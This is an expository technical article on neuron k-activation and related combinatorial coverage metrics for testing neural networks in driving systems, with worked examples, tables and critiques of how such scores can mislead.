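# Neuron k-activation and activation patterns as measures of scenario coverage in neural network driving systems

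## Background: driving scenarios, neurons and coverage tables

Neuron k-activation measures how thoroughly a data set exercises one layer of a neural network. It is the share of possible on-off combinations, across all groups of k neurons in that layer, that the data produces; the groups are usually pairs or triples. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* for networks that detect vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, predict what other drivers intend, or control a car directly. They worked at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, and at DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier. They wanted measures that took little computation, partly to check whether the data had left out important driving situations.

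The metric is based on a table that records which combinations of weather, road surface and similar properties appear in a set of images. The neuron version replaces these properties with neurons.

### Scenarios, completeness and test coverage

An operating condition is a labelled property of a driving scene with a finite list of values. Cheng and colleagues use weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), road surface (stone, mud, tarmac) and road shape (straight, curvy). A scenario combines one value from each condition, such as (sunny, stone, straight). These three conditions give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios. Any photograph with matching labels is an example, so thousands of quite different photographs can represent the same scenario.

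Engineers draw such conditions from the operational design domain, the description of where and when a driving system should work. It includes environmental conditions, geographical features, traffic rules and operational constraints (Wiesbrock, 2026, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*). The data is complete if it contains every kind of situation that matters for the intended use. Engineers cannot check this directly because no one has a list of all such situations. They can check how much of a written list the data covers, but the result is only as reliable as the list.

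Software engineers have long used such substitutes. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, defines coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has met its objectives, usually expressed as a percentage. Coverage gives testers a rule for when to stop. The guide separates requirements coverage, which shows whether the tests address each written requirement, from structural coverage, which shows how much of the code the tests executed. A table of driving scenarios is closer to requirements coverage, since people write its entries beforehand, while the neuron measures are closer to structural coverage.

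The alternative in driving has often been to count miles or hours of testing. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in June 2026, criticises this practice because even long tests may never include a rare combination of circumstances. The page's example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, in which a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car combined.

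### A layer of ReLU neurons and its activation pattern

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by coefficients learned in training, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The networks discussed here mostly use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when it is zero. A layer's activation pattern for one input lists the state of each neuron in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

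*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, a and b, and its first hidden layer has three neurons, whose weighted sums are 4a + b, −2b and −a + b.

| Input (a, b) | Sums | Outputs after ReLU | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 101 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9, −1, 0.4 | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 101 |
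| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 100 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 010 |

The first two inputs produce different outputs but the same activation pattern, because the pattern records which side of zero each sum fell on, not how far from zero it was.

The second neuron's sum in the third row is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues count such a neuron as active, which would change the pattern from 100 to 110. This would affect the coverage count by putting the input in a different cell of the table, but it wouldn't change the network's output. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) points out that both branches of the function yield the same value at zero.

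### Why MC/DC does not transfer

Aviation guidance requires software of the highest criticality, level A, to meet a strict structural measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is an expression on which the program branches, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts that make it up. Under MC/DC, testers must see every decision and every condition take both outcomes, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. For the decision "A or B", Hayhurst and colleagues use three tests: only A true, only B true, and both false. A decision with n conditions generally takes at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination of outcomes takes 2ⁿ.

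Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, argued that MC/DC becomes either trivial or unmanageable on a neural network. If the activation function is the arctangent, a smooth curve, no neuron contains an if-then-else branch and a single test satisfies MC/DC. If it is ReLU, every neuron contains such a branch, and the number of possible branch combinations doubles with each added neuron. The ReLU part of the argument is looser, because MC/DC does not require testing every combination of branches across the network. A ReLU branch has just one condition, whether the sum is above zero, so a literal reading of MC/DC would only require each neuron to be on in some test and off in another. That makes the criterion weak for ReLU networks too. Sun and colleagues note that a few training inputs can be enough to switch on every neuron at least once.

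A more basic obstacle, which NIST puts first, is that a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, whereas MC/DC assumes logic that somebody wrote. A programmer writes a branch in ordinary code to distinguish two cases, but no one decides what a given neuron should distinguish.

Sun and colleagues therefore adapted the criterion to networks. They treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers when the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer that switches between the tests and the later neuron switches too. In the small network, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair formed by the first neuron of each hidden layer. The earlier neuron's sum goes from 0.4 to −1, and the later neuron's from 0.8 to −14. This result depends on their convention for zero, because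 if a zero output counted as off, the second neuron of the earlier layer would also switch and the pair would not be covered.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, were sceptical of such structural measures. They wrote that these measures are less likely to bring direct benefits as long as engineers cannot fix the meaning of an individual neuron and can only guess at it afterwards. They preferred to divide up the input space. All three nevertheless went on to co-author the paper that introduced neuron k-activation.

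### The coverage table

When more than a few conditions divide the input space, covering every scenario is impractical, so the goal is instead to cover every combination of values of any k conditions, where k is small. The share of those combinations that appears in a data set is its k-projection coverage. With k = 2, the table has one cell for each pair of values from two different conditions.

The example with weather, surface and road shape has 21 cells, made up of 3 × 3 = 9 for weather with surface, 3 × 2 = 6 for weather with shape and 3 × 2 = 6 for surface with shape. The numbers in the table below show which of three scenarios fills a cell: 1 is (sunny, stone, straight), 2 is (rainy, tarmac, curvy) and 3 is (cloudy, mud, curvy). Dashes mark places where a condition would be paired with itself.

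| | stone | mud | tarmac | straight | curvy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sunny** | 1 | | | 1 | |
| **cloudy** | | 3 | | | 3 |
| **rainy** | | | 2 | | 2 |
| **straight** | 1 | | | – | – |
| **curvy** | | 3 | 2 | – | – |

Every scenario contains three pairs. The first two scenarios have no value in common, so they fill six cells and reach 6/21, or 29 percent. The third fills three more cells and brings coverage to 9/21, or 43 percent. (The paper on dependability metrics, the source of this example, misprints the first denominator as 2+6+6; it should be 9+6+6, as in the second fraction.) Completing the table takes at least nine scenarios, because each of the nine weather-surface pairs needs a different one. Nine well-chosen scenarios out of the eighteen possible are also enough.

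The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. If there are n conditions with v values each, the table for combinations of k conditions has (n choose k) × vᵏ cells. For 20 conditions of three values:

| What the data has to contain | Number |
|---|---|
| every scenario | 3,486,784,401 |
| every pair of values | 1,710 |
| every triple | 30,780 |
| every combination of four | 392,445 |
| every combination of six | 28,256,040 |

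The first three rows come from an example by Cheng and colleagues, except that their paper gives 10,260 for triples. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of 20, and 10,260 is that number multiplied by 3² instead of the 3³ in the formula. The last two rows apply the same formula to larger k.

These are numbers of cells. The number of images needed to fill them can be far smaller, because one image with 20 labels fills 190 pair cells. Filling all 1,710 pair cells takes at least nine images. Since so few images can fill the pair table, a full table supports only limited conclusions.

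*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,104 hours, into scenario classes and reports that they covered 26 percent of the classes in the full scheme. A reduced scheme, which kept only two of the layers of description, reached 100 percent after 12,233 segments. Dropping whole groups of properties differs from taking all pairs, but both make full coverage achievable by ignoring most of what distinguishes one scene from another.

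### How much a pair table can show

These tables come from combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing that uses covering arrays, which are sets of tests chosen so that every combination of t settings occurs at least once. *TestifAI* (2026), a study of deep learning systems under combined image disturbances, explains that the approach assumes most failures come from interactions of a few factors. If this is right, a test set that includes all small combinations will trigger most failures without including every full combination.

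There is evidence for the assumption, though it does not single out pairs. NIST states that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, and recommends testing combinations of five to seven for high assurance. It also cites a 2023 comparison of test methods for driving systems by Klück and colleagues, in which tests built on combinations of three factors found every type of fault under study, while search-based and random testing missed some types in some experiments. The truck crash needed four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, a high trailer and an awkward angle. A data set could cover every pair of these and still have no image with all four.

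A large test suite can leave gaps even in the pair table. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests contained every possible pair of values for 82 percent of the pairs of variables, but missed at least one for the rest. The engineers had prepared the tests carefully, but had not designed them to cover every pair.

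Their page also shows how the score can change with the definition. In a small example with four tests on four binary variables, two of the six pairs of variables have all four value combinations, so Kuhn and colleagues give the simple 2-way coverage as 2/6, or 33 percent. Each of the other four pairs has at least two of the four combinations. K-projection coverage counts cells, one for each value combination of each pair, so the same tests score at least 16 out of 24, or 67 percent. A reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

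Such tables can also compare two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as above, under the name t-way combinatorial coverage, and adds a set difference measure, which is the share of value combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. It is zero if the training data contains every combination in the test data and one if it contains none. For a network in operation, this measure may be more useful than coverage because computing it doesn't require deciding which combinations could occur in the world.

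### Weights and constraints

A single photograph of a rainy bend is too little for training or testing. Cheng and colleagues therefore let experts assign a whole-number weight to each value of each condition, and the weights of a cell's values determine how many examples the cell needs. They normally multiply the weights, though their definition also allows adding them or taking the largest. Examples beyond the required number don't count, so a cell that needs four images and has forty is counted as having four.

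Suppose, in the running example, that rain has weight 3, a curvy road weight 2 and everything else weight 1. The cell (rainy, curvy) now needs six images. The weather-surface part of the table requires 15 examples, the weather-shape part 15 and the surface-shape part 9, which is 39 altogether. The three scenarios from before, with one image each, still contribute nine, and coverage falls from 43 percent to 9/39, or 23 percent. (Readers who check the weighted example in the original paper will find 1/13 as its result; the sum there is 5/75, which is 1/15.)

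These weights reflect experts' judgments of importance. Wiesbrock objects that the approach ignores how often situations occur, and that without this information no test result can be used to judge performance in use. He gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Two testers both cover both animals, but the one with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while the one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, accuracy would be 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock concludes that test data must be representative as well as complete. Experts could choose weights that follow frequencies, but this would only partly solve the problem, because a product of separate weights cannot express that mud and rain tend to occur together.

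A constraint removes combinations that cannot occur. On a road with one lane, no car can drive in a second lane, so leaving that cell in the table would keep coverage below 100 percent. *ComOpT* (2021), a later tool that reuses the same encoding to test whole driving systems, excludes left turns on a straight road. With constraints applied, the formula counts only cells that at least one permitted scenario could fill. This raises the score for an unchanged data set. In one of the original paper's abstract examples, a rule that reduces 27 possible scenarios to 21 raises coverage from 3/27 to 3/21. A mistaken constraint therefore raises the score while hiding a real situation.

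### Computing coverage and finding the next scenario

Constraints also make coverage harder to compute. For full scenarios, the denominator is the number of value combinations that satisfy all the rules, and Cheng and colleagues show that computing exact coverage is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula. Projection makes the problem easier because, for a fixed k, the number of cells grows polynomially with the number of conditions, and for each cell a program only has to check whether some permitted scenario fits it. This puts the computation in the class NP. Without constraints, the check is unnecessary and the computation runs in polynomial time.

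When k = 1, a simple procedure finds the smallest set of new scenarios that fills the gaps. It takes a missing value from each condition, combines them into a scenario and repeats. For k = 3, it is NP-hard to decide whether a single new scenario can raise coverage by a given amount, even with no constraints. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a coverage table. Each 3-SAT clause involves three variables and fails for exactly one combination of their values, which is marked in the table as a cell already filled. A new scenario that fills an empty cell for every triple of conditions must then avoid all the failing combinations, so it solves the 3-SAT problem.

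In practice the authors hand the search to a solver for 0-1 integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which every variable is either 0 or 1. The steps are these:

1. Each value of each condition gets a variable, and exactly one variable per condition must be 1. The choice spells out a scenario.
2. Each cell that still lacks examples gets a variable too. For the cell (sunny, mud) the program includes the constraint 0 ≤ sunny + mud − 2 × cell ≤ 1. If the scenario contains both values, the cell variable has to be 1; otherwise it has to be 0.
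3. The solver maximises the sum of the cell variables, which is the number of gaps that the new scenario helps to fill.

Each search returns the single best scenario available, and engineers repeat the search until the coverage table is full. The resulting sequence of scenarios may not be the shortest possible.

### Two examples from driving

The first demonstration used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to produce images for a camera-based detector of the car in front. Cheng and colleagues chose six conditions: weather, with three values, and five others with two values each (straight or curvy lane, one or two lanes, the lane the car occupies, a vehicle ahead, an oncoming vehicle). That gives 70 pair cells, or 69 after the one-lane rule excludes one. They began with five existing images, then used the solver to generate scenarios and the simulator to render them. Six generated images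 completed the table.

Eleven images are thus enough for 100 percent pair coverage here, but they can show at most 15 percent of the 72 full scenarios that the rule permits. The experiment shows that the search and the image generation work together. It did not test whether the additional images reduced the detector's errors or whether simulated images could replace real ones.

The second example comes from *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), which describes an open-source toolbox that includes the projection measure. The paper applies the measure to six photographs of one location on the German A9 motorway near Munich. The conditions are weather (cloudy, rainy, sunny), day or night, inner or outer lane, curvature (straight, bending left, bending right) and a dry or wet surface. These conditions give 72 possible scenarios and 57 pair cells. The six photographs show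 6 of the 72 scenarios, or 8.3 percent, but fill 32 of the 57 cells, or 56 percent. The solver proposes a seventh picture showing a cloudy night on the inner lane of a dry road bending right. Every picture contains ten pairs, and seven of the pairs in this one would be new, bringing the total to 39.

Cheng and colleagues call the result "a relative form of completeness". It is relative to the values they list, so situations missing from the list do not lower the score. They warn against collecting only sunny images for a car that must also drive in snow, but snow is not among the three weather values in their example, so the table could be full without one snowy image. They also suggest a constraint that forbids sunny weather at night, which, with these values, leaves no cell for a cloudless night.

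Researchers are still working on input tables of this kind. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes methods and tools under development for measuring how much of the input space a test environment covers, with self-driving cars as an example. The page, last updated in July 2025, covers a joint project with Virginia Tech. Before anyone can enter an image in such a table, a person or a program must label it with a value for every operating condition, and the table cannot include a property that nobody labeled. An activation pattern needs no labels, because the network produces one for every image it processes.

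## The neuron k-activation metric

In the coverage table for neuron k-activation, each neuron of the chosen layer takes the place of an operating condition and has two values, on and off. Cheng and colleagues compute the score as follows:

neuron k-activation = number of filled cells / ((c choose k) × 2ᵏ)

Here c is the number of neurons in the layer, and the denominator is the total number of cells. This is the formula for k-projection coverage with two values per condition, and later papers on the toolkit call the metric neuron k-projection coverage.

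### Computing the score

1. The engineer chooses a layer and a value of k, usually 2 or 3, and a program sets up an empty table.
2. The program runs every image through the network and records which neurons in the layer are on.
3. For each image and each group of k neurons, it marks the cell that matches their states. A cell that already has a mark stays as it is.
4. After the last image, the program divides the number of marked cells by the total.

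Cheng and colleagues intend the metric for layers close to the network's output. They treat an active ReLU neuron as a sign that the network has detected a feature, and they expect the late layers to contain the high-level features. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built a testing tool for driving networks called DeepTest, similarly say that early layers extract edges and directions, while deeper ones identify objects such as stop signs and other cars. If one neuron did respond to stop signs and another to cars, the cell for "stop sign on, car off" would represent a scene with a stop sign and no car, without anyone having to describe or label that scene. Cells in an early layer would represent combinations of edges instead.

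A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible activation patterns, a number with 78 digits. The tables for pairs and triples are much smaller:

| Neurons in the layer | Cells at k = 1 | Cells at k = 2 | Cells at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 8,064 | 333,312 |
| 256 | 512 | 130,560 | 22,108,160 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 523,264 | 177,909,760 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,384,512 | 11,436,474,368 |

With one bit per cell, the pair table for 256 neurons takes up 16 kilobytes and the triple table 2.8 megabytes. At k = 4, the table for the same layer would have about 2.8 billion cells and take up 350 megabytes. Running time also grows with k, because each image marks one cell for every group of k neurons, which means 32,640 cells in the pair table and 2,763,520 in the triple table.

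For pairs of neurons, a program can use a matrix product as a shortcut. If it stores the activation patterns as a matrix A of ones and zeros, with one row per image and one column per neuron, then AᵀA gives the number of images in which both neurons of each pair are on. The counts for the other three combinations follow by subtraction. If one neuron is on in 300 out of 1,000 images, another in 200, and both in 50, then only the first is on in 250, only the second in 150, and neither in 550.

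The score ignores these counts, so a cell with one image contributes as much as a cell with a thousand. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping such counts. They write that almost every test exercises almost every neuron and that behaviour varies with the output values, so activating a neuron once or a few times may not expose a fault. Their tool therefore reports how many tests covered each item as well as whether any did.

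### A layer with four neurons

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which four inputs produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 in a layer of four neurons. The layer has six pairs of neurons, each with four possible combinations, which makes 24 cells.

| Pair of neurons | Combinations in the four patterns | New combinations from 0110 and 1001 |
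|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| 1 and 3 | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| 1 and 4 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| 2 and 3 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| 2 and 4 | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |

The four patterns fill 20 of the 24 cells, or 83.3 percent. Neurons 1 and 3 always have the same state, as do neurons 2 and 4, so each of those pairs has two empty cells. Two more inputs, with the patterns 0110 and 1001, fill these cells and raise the score to 100 percent, although ten of the layer's 16 possible patterns have still not occurred.

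Larger groups expose some of what is missing:

| k | Score with four patterns | Score with six patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% |
| 2 | 20/24 = 83.3% | 24/24 = 100% |
| 3 | 16/32 = 50% | 24/32 = 75% |
| 4 | 4/16 = 25% | 6/16 = 37.5% |

At k = 3, for example, none of the six patterns has neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off. All six have an even number of active neurons. Adding the other two even patterns, 0011 and 1100, would cover every combination of states for any three neurons, because the fourth neuron can always be set to make the number of active neurons even. The score at k = 3 would then be 100 percent, even though half of all patterns, those with an odd number of active neurons, had never occurred.

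### Dense coverage, sparse coverage and completeness

Ma and colleagues developed their measures for DeepCT, a tool that generates tests for neural networks. Their t-way combination dense coverage uses the same formula as neuron k-activation, with t in place of k. They also define two measures that treat partly filled groups differently.

Sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the data contains every on-off combination. In the example with four patterns, four of the six pairs are complete, so sparse coverage is 66.7 percent, while dense coverage is 83.3 percent. Sparse coverage differs from dense coverage in the same way that Kuhn and colleagues' simple coverage, described in the background section, differs from k-projection coverage.

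(p, t)-completeness is the share of groups of t neurons for which the data contains at least a fraction p of their possible combinations. Every pair in the example has at least two of its four combinations, so (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100 percent. Only four of the six pairs have all four, so (1, 2)-completeness is 66.7 percent, equal to the sparse coverage. For pairs, p must be above 0.25 to be useful, because a single input already gives each pair one of its four combinations.

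The three figures can differ greatly. Suppose the layer instead produces 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, with exactly one neuron on each time. Every pair of neurons then shows the combinations 00, 01 and 10, but never 11. Dense coverage is 75 percent, (0.75, 2)-completeness is 100 percent and sparse coverage is zero.

The same thing can happen in any larger layer. With 256 neurons and 256 images, each of which activates one different neuron, neuron k-activation reaches 75 percent at k = 2 although no two neurons have ever been on together. If neurons detect features, the missing quarter contains every case of two features in the same image. A tester who looked only at the dense score would see a fairly good result, while sparse coverage would show the gap immediately. The simplest remedy is to report coverage of 00, 01, 10 and 11 separately, since an average hides which of them is missing.

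### How the score grows

Any single input produces one of the 2ᵏ possible activation patterns in each group of k neurons, so it scores exactly 1/2ᵏ regardless of its content. That is 50 percent at k = 1, 25 percent at k = 2 and 12.5 percent at k = 3. A score of 30 percent at k = 2 is therefore only slightly above the minimum. N inputs can score at most N/2ᵏ, so full coverage takes at least four inputs at k = 2 and at least eight at k = 3.

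The gain from another input depends on how much its pattern differs from earlier ones. If a second pattern differs from the first in d positions, it fills one new cell for every group of k neurons that includes at least one of those d, for a total of (c choose k) − (c−d choose k) new cells. In a layer of 256 neurons, a second pattern that differs in 10 positions adds 2,505 pair cells and raises the score from 25 to 26.9 percent. The score rises to 43.8 percent if the second pattern differs in 128 positions, and to 50 percent if every neuron changes state.

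The score cannot rise when k increases. In particular, a full table at k means a full table at k − 1, because every combination of k − 1 neurons is part of some combination of k neurons. The score at k = 2 is also never higher than the square of the score at k = 1. This follows from adding up all the pairs, since a pair with one neuron that never changes state can fill at most two of its four cells, and a pair with two such neurons can fill only one. If half the neurons in a layer never change state, the score is 75 percent at k = 1 and at most 56 percent at k = 2.

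As with operating conditions, a few inputs can fill a large table. For 256 neurons, twelve suitable activation patterns would fill all 130,560 pair cells. The construction comes from the theory of binary covering arrays, on which Cheng and colleagues draw:

1. In one image, every neuron is on.
2. In the remaining eleven, each neuron is on in exactly five, and no two neurons have the same five.
3. There are 462 ways to choose five images out of eleven, which is enough for 256 neurons.

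Any two neurons are both on in the image from step 1. Since their sets of five differ but have the same size, each neuron is on in some image where the other is off. The two sets together include at most ten of the eleven images, so both neurons are off in at least one, which completes the four combinations. With one image fewer, the same method would work for only 210 neurons.

The formula allows a data set to score 100 percent at k = 2 with only twelve of the 2²⁵⁶ patterns. However, there may be no photographs that produce these twelve patterns, and some combinations may be impossible for a particular network.

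Filling the whole pair table by chance would not take many more images. If every neuron behaved like an independent coin toss, 50 images would fill it with a probability of more than 92 percent. If each neuron is instead on in only one percent of images, again independently, any given pair is on together in one image out of 10,000, and it takes roughly 127,000 images before all 32,640 pairs are likely to have been on together at least once. Two networks can therefore score very differently on the same images just because one has rarer activations. This makes it hard to set one target score for all networks, or to compare data sets scored on different networks.

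### Filling empty cells

To raise the score, engineers have to find inputs that produce new combinations. They can't work out what to photograph from an empty cell for "neuron 17 on, neuron 40 off", as they could from an empty cell such as (rainy, curvy) in a table of operating conditions.

Programs can search for a suitable input instead. Cheng and colleagues' toolkit includes test generation for pairs of neurons, with examples for a network that recognises German traffic signs and another that recognises handwritten digits. Ma and colleagues start from an existing image. For a ReLU network, they write the required neuron states as linear constraints, and a solver looks for the smallest change to the image that satisfies them, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

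An image produced in this way can fill an empty cell and raise the score while showing the same scene as before, with no new weather, road or vehicle. Someone therefore has to look at the images that caused a rise in neuron k-activation before treating the rise as better scenario coverage.

### Measured scores

In practice, a score can stay close to the minimum. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) reports pair coverage for a convolutional layer of YOLOv3, an object detector, after averaging the layer's output to 255 values. Forty images filled 32,893 of the 129,540 cells (25.39 percent), compared with the 32,385 (25 percent) that one image would have filled.

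These figures imply that 253 of the 255 values had the same state in all forty images. With 253 fixed values and two that change, pairs of fixed values fill 31,878 cells, and pairs of one fixed and one changing value fill 1,012. The pair of changing values can fill up to four more. If it fills three, the total is 32,893, and no other number of changing values gives that total. With 509 images the score rose only to 25.58 percent, and the rise is about what one more changing value would add.

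The averages hardly ever crossed the threshold, so almost any set of images might have scored about the same, and the low score does not mean that the images were alike. A target such as 80 percent would not have made sense for this layer either. Sahu and colleagues also report 176,847 filled pair cells out of 523,264 for a layer of 512 neurons, which is 33.8 percent (the paper misprints the ratio). At least 84 neurons must have changed state to fill that many cells. In both cases the score at k = 1 would be easier to interpret than the score at k = 2, because it shows directly what share of the neurons ever changed state.

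### Neuron coverage and the choice of threshold

Neuron coverage is the older and simpler measure. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) defined it as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as zero, for at least one test input. (The paper's formula has "for all" inputs, but its text requires at least one.) They proposed it as a counterpart to code coverage, which is of little use for neural networks. In most of the systems they examined, one randomly chosen input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

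In their illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so neuron coverage is 62.5 percent. Neuron k-activation at k = 1 would have 16 cells for the same neurons, two for each neuron, one for on and one for off. The picture fills eight of these cells, so its coverage is 50 percent, as it would be for any single picture.

Cheng and colleagues note that their metric at k = 1 subsumes neuron coverage for a single layer. A score of 100 percent at k = 1 requires every neuron to be on at least once and off at least once. Below that score, the two measures can rank data sets differently. A single image that activates every neuron has a neuron coverage of 100 percent but scores 50 percent at k = 1. A data set in which three quarters of the neurons change state and the rest are always off has a lower neuron coverage, 75 percent, but a higher score at k = 1, 87.5 percent.

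Pei and colleagues' motivating example involves a gap that only shows up when neurons are measured in pairs. They imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. It mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. A photograph of an ordinary face would activate the nose neuron and one of a red car would activate the red neuron, so neuron coverage would show no gap. At k = 2, the cell in which both neurons are on would still be empty, because neither photograph activates them together. Pei and colleagues add that a neuron cannot always be matched to an object or property in this way.

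The threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues calculated coverage at four thresholds for several networks, using the standard test set for each. The networks included LeNet-1, which classifies handwritten digits; ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs; and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a runway.

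| Threshold | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.5 | 30.95% | 99.16% | 61.76% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 13.99% | 52.94% |

The networks and test images are the same in every row. TinyTaxiNet has the lowest coverage of the three networks at a threshold of zero and the highest at 0.75. A reported neuron coverage of 60 percent therefore means little without the threshold.

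Raising the threshold never increases neuron coverage, because it makes neurons harder to activate. It can raise or lower the neuron k-activation score, because that metric also counts off states. If the threshold is so low that every neuron is always on, or so high that every neuron is always off, the score is 1/2ᵏ. Between these extremes it can be much higher. An engineer could therefore improve the score by adjusting the threshold, without adding any images. Fixing the threshold before looking at the data prevents this.

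### Convolutional and recurrent layers

In a fully connected layer, each neuron has one output per image. Driving networks that use camera images usually also have convolutional layers, which apply small filters at many positions in the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with one value per position, so computing neuron k-activation first requires deciding what counts as a neuron.

In a layer with 64 filters and feature maps of 56 × 56 values, treating every position as a separate neuron would give 200,704 neurons and about 80.6 billion pair cells. It would also count the same feature separately at two neighbouring positions. With one value per filter, the table has only 8,064 pair cells.

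Researchers have reduced a feature map to one state in different ways. Tian and colleagues average the map and compare the result with a threshold of 0.2, after scaling by the outputs of the whole layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes filter coverage, which counts a filter as on if more than half of its neurons have positive outputs.

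These rules can give different results for the same image. Suppose a distant pedestrian makes a filter output 2 at nine positions in a 56 × 56 map and zero everywhere else, so the average over all 3,136 positions is about 0.006. The filter is on with ReLU and a threshold of zero, but off with a threshold of 0.2 on the unscaled average. It is also off under the majority rule, because only nine positions are positive.

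Averaging with a high threshold and the majority rule both miss the small objects that a driving engineer most needs to find. With a threshold of zero, a faint response anywhere in the image switches the filter on, so many filters may never be off. Comparing the largest value in the map with a threshold above zero would detect the small pedestrian without counting every faint response, but the engineer would still have to choose the threshold.

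If a program scales the outputs by dividing each one by the largest in its layer, a neuron can also switch from on to off because another neuron's output has increased, even though its own has not changed. The table would then partly record the relative strength of outputs within an image, rather than the presence of a feature.

Recurrent networks process a sequence of frames and feed earlier results back into the calculation. Tian and colleagues unroll this loop and count the same neuron at each time step as a separate neuron, so a recurrent layer with 64 neurons and ten frames has 640. For neuron k-activation, this increases the pair table from 8,064 cells to 817,920. Some of the new cells represent changes over time, such as a neuron that is off in one frame and on in the next, which could be relevant when a car has just entered the road. The size of the table also depends on the length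 of the sequence, so scores for sequences of different lengths are not comparable.

### Smooth activation functions

With ReLU, zero is a natural boundary between off and on. Pei and colleagues point out that a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so a neuron that is off for an image contributes nothing. Other activation functions don't have such a state.

The sigmoid function is the clearest case because its output is always between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues count a neuron as off when its output is zero or less and on when its output is above zero. A sigmoid neuron is therefore on for every input, and the pair score stays at 25 percent however many images the data contains. Sigmoid neurons would need a different threshold, such as 0.5, which is the output when the weighted sum is zero.

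GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth function common in transformers, the type of network behind large language models and many recent vision systems. It multiplies the weighted sum x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For large positive sums the result is close to x, and for very negative sums it is close to zero. In between, it dips below zero:

| Weighted sum | ReLU output | GELU output |
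|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 |

GELU's output has the same sign as its input, so a program can still apply the rule for ReLU and record the same ones and zeros for the same sums. However, "off" no longer means that the neuron's output is zero. A neuron with a sum of −0.75 counts as off but outputs −0.170, which is about three times the magnitude of the output from an "on" neuron with a sum of 0.1. The curve also passes smoothly through zero, with no distinctive change there to separate the two states.

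A neuron can also be classified by the size of its output, regardless of sign. The MathWorks software package *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* counts a neuron as active if the absolute value of its output exceeds the threshold after rescaling and spatial averaging. Applied directly to the GELU outputs above with a threshold of 0.1, this rule would count the neuron at −0.75 as active and the one at 0.1 as inactive, the reverse of the sign rule. It preserves the idea that an inactive neuron has little influence, but it groups strong positive and strong negative outputs together, although they can have opposite effects on the next layer.

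Engineers could also divide each neuron's output into more than two ranges. Usman and colleagues describe k-multisection neuron coverage, which does this for single neurons. It splits the range that a neuron covered during training into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. (Here k is the number of sections, not the size of a group of neurons.) Extending this to pairs requires tracking many more cells. With ten sections per neuron, a layer of 256 neurons has 3,264,000 pair cells, and one image fills one percent of them. The boundaries would also depend on the training data, so a narrow training set would produce narrow sections.

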